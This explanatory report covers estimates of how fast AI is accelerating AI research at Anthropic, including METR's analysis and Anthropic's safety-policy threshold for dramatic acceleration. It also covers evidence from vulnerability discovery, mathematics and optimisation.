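| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
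| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval comfortably excludes steady progress, but it accounts only for chance within one analysis. The choice of analysis matters just as much, and some reasonable choices leave hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

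METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

A faster slope does not show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, on the main estimate, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old value without help from AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

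Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the 80% figure. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

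### A step at Claude Mythos or a steeper slope

Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a jump instead of a gear shift. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family above its Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats Mythos Preview's AECI score as eight months of ordinary progress made in two, a jump of about half a year by AI Impacts' measure. But according to Todd, outside estimates on the public index put the model on trend. Mythos Preview was also a single data point, and its lead might have come from extra computing power.

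Epoch AI's public scores contain a similar step. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic's highest score rose by about 16 points a year, only a quarter faster than before. Twelve days after Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 scored almost 5 points higher. The acceleration therefore looks slight in data ending in May but large in data ending in June.

Anthropic's unreleased models fill some of the gaps between these releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only public models could reasonably infer one step at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out because their capabilities keep rising steeply after the step. Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

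A jump and a gear shift can also occur together, as they may have in 2024. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the points quite well. The commenter also noticed that two internal models seem to be versions of models Anthropic released. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year, so they add less independent evidence than two new models would.

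The distinction affects the forecast. If Mythos was only a larger model, Anthropic could repeat the gain only by building an even larger one. Under the combination dprkay prefers, the lead over the old trend keeps widening, but more slowly than METR's main estimate implies.

### Each company's own speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation of the timing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. In this account, the industry's break in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI soon held most of the records, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, and the overall record is not rising four times as fast as before. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning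 that OpenAI had a year earlier.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table measures each company's progress between two of its models.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
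| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

The dates fit nostalgebraist's account, but the size of OpenAI's speed-up depends almost entirely on which model the measurement starts with. The speed-up is eightfold if it starts with GPT-4, but 1.6-fold if it starts with an OpenAI model from January 2022, because the company's earlier pace is then about 10 points a year.

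This account would also explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers. The data from before October 2025 then already include OpenAI's faster pace, so the later change looks smaller. The account is partly compatible with METR's view, since METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025.

The late arrival of reasoning models cannot by itself explain a break at the end of 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February of that year. The model scored 7.5 points higher than the company's previous best, but progress over the next seven months was fairly slow. The explanation works only if Anthropic expanded reasoning training long after starting it, which outsiders cannot verify.

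Future scores could help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic has only adopted a method that OpenAI already used, its pace of improvement should hold steady at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI research assistants are the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and companies that first sped up in 2024 should speed up again.

Google DeepMind had reported no such change by October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. AI can therefore write most of the code without a visible change in the pace of progress.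 But a month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The index could have risen steadily even as AI contributed more, if AI's help was making up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

### When a gear shift becomes a threshold

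These slopes matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

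Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that overall progress had sped up by more than this, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

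No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the true multiple could easily be above or below 2, and if it is close to 2, a clear answer could take many months. The policy lets the company act sooner by counting an expected doubling. A one-off jump worth a year of progress could also trigger the rule by mistake, because it would double the measured pace for that year. The word "sustained" applies to the old rate, so the company still has to decide how long the new rate must last.

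The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the noise. On METR's figures, Anthropic has nearly reached the threshold when compared only with its own earlier models, but is well short of it when the comparison includes models from all developers.

Cotra points out that a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. AI improves through more computing power and better software. If the two contributed equally before, and computing power grows no faster now, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. New software ideas require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't increase, tripling the output of ideas takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of the speed-up. Because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner,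 she puts the present figure at perhaps ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. She calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the slope of a capability index is an insensitive measure of automation, because researchers could become two or three times as productive before the slope changed enough to detect.

### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

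If AI has sped up research, the effect should appear in the rate of discovery as well as in tests of AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public time series on software vulnerabilities, mathematics and optimisation, and looks for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

The increase is sharpest for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers two widely used open-source projects (cURL, which transfers data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts it), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column converts the figures for part of 2026 to a yearly rate.

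| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

These increases are far too large to be ordinary variation, but they include flaws of every severity, and serious flaws have generally increased less than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years later, so that gap may still close. Companies have also been spending much more on finding flaws. And if AI is clearing a backlog of old flaws, the rate of discovery should fall once the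 backlog is gone, as growth does in a country that has finished catching up.

In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted each month rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Progress on lists of open problems is a better measure, though a slow one. Mathematicians had solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list by the end of 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026 there were solutions to two more and to half of a third, and AI had contributed to one of the two and to the half. If the half counts as a solution, the chance of at least three solutions in that time at the earlier rate is about one in ten. METR therefore called the acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. The evidence has become much stronger since then, with a proof in November, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which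 is on three of METR's other lists.

METR found no dramatic acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. The chess program Stockfish had been gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and none of that gain came from AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. This surprised METR because AI systems had set records on individual optimisation problems. It suggests that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. If so, these public data would leave out the discoveries that matter most for the speed-up at Anthropic.

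One of METR's seven optimisation series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since had a very large jump. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered its best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that lowers it to 2.25. At the rate since 2010, that drop would have taken about 700 years. An AI-generated proof the following month showed that no method can do better, so this jump cannot be the start of a gear shift.

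The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate AI's progress at real work. In his favor, the benchmarks that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, and METR considers it uncertain how well Anthropic's gains on well-specified tasks carry over to broader ability. But benchmarks can overstate how useful models are without overstating how much progress has sped up. If models were always half as useful as their scores suggested, a doubling in the pace of the scores would still mean a doubling in the pace of useful progress. Naam's argument counts against the recent breaks only if the gap between scores and usefulness has widened, which could happen if companies now train models more directly to score well on benchmarks. The discoveries in security and mathematics are evidence that at least some of the acceleration is real, but in both fields it is much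 easier to check an answer than to find one. For work that is hard to check, such as management or most medical research, no frontier series is long enough to show a break.
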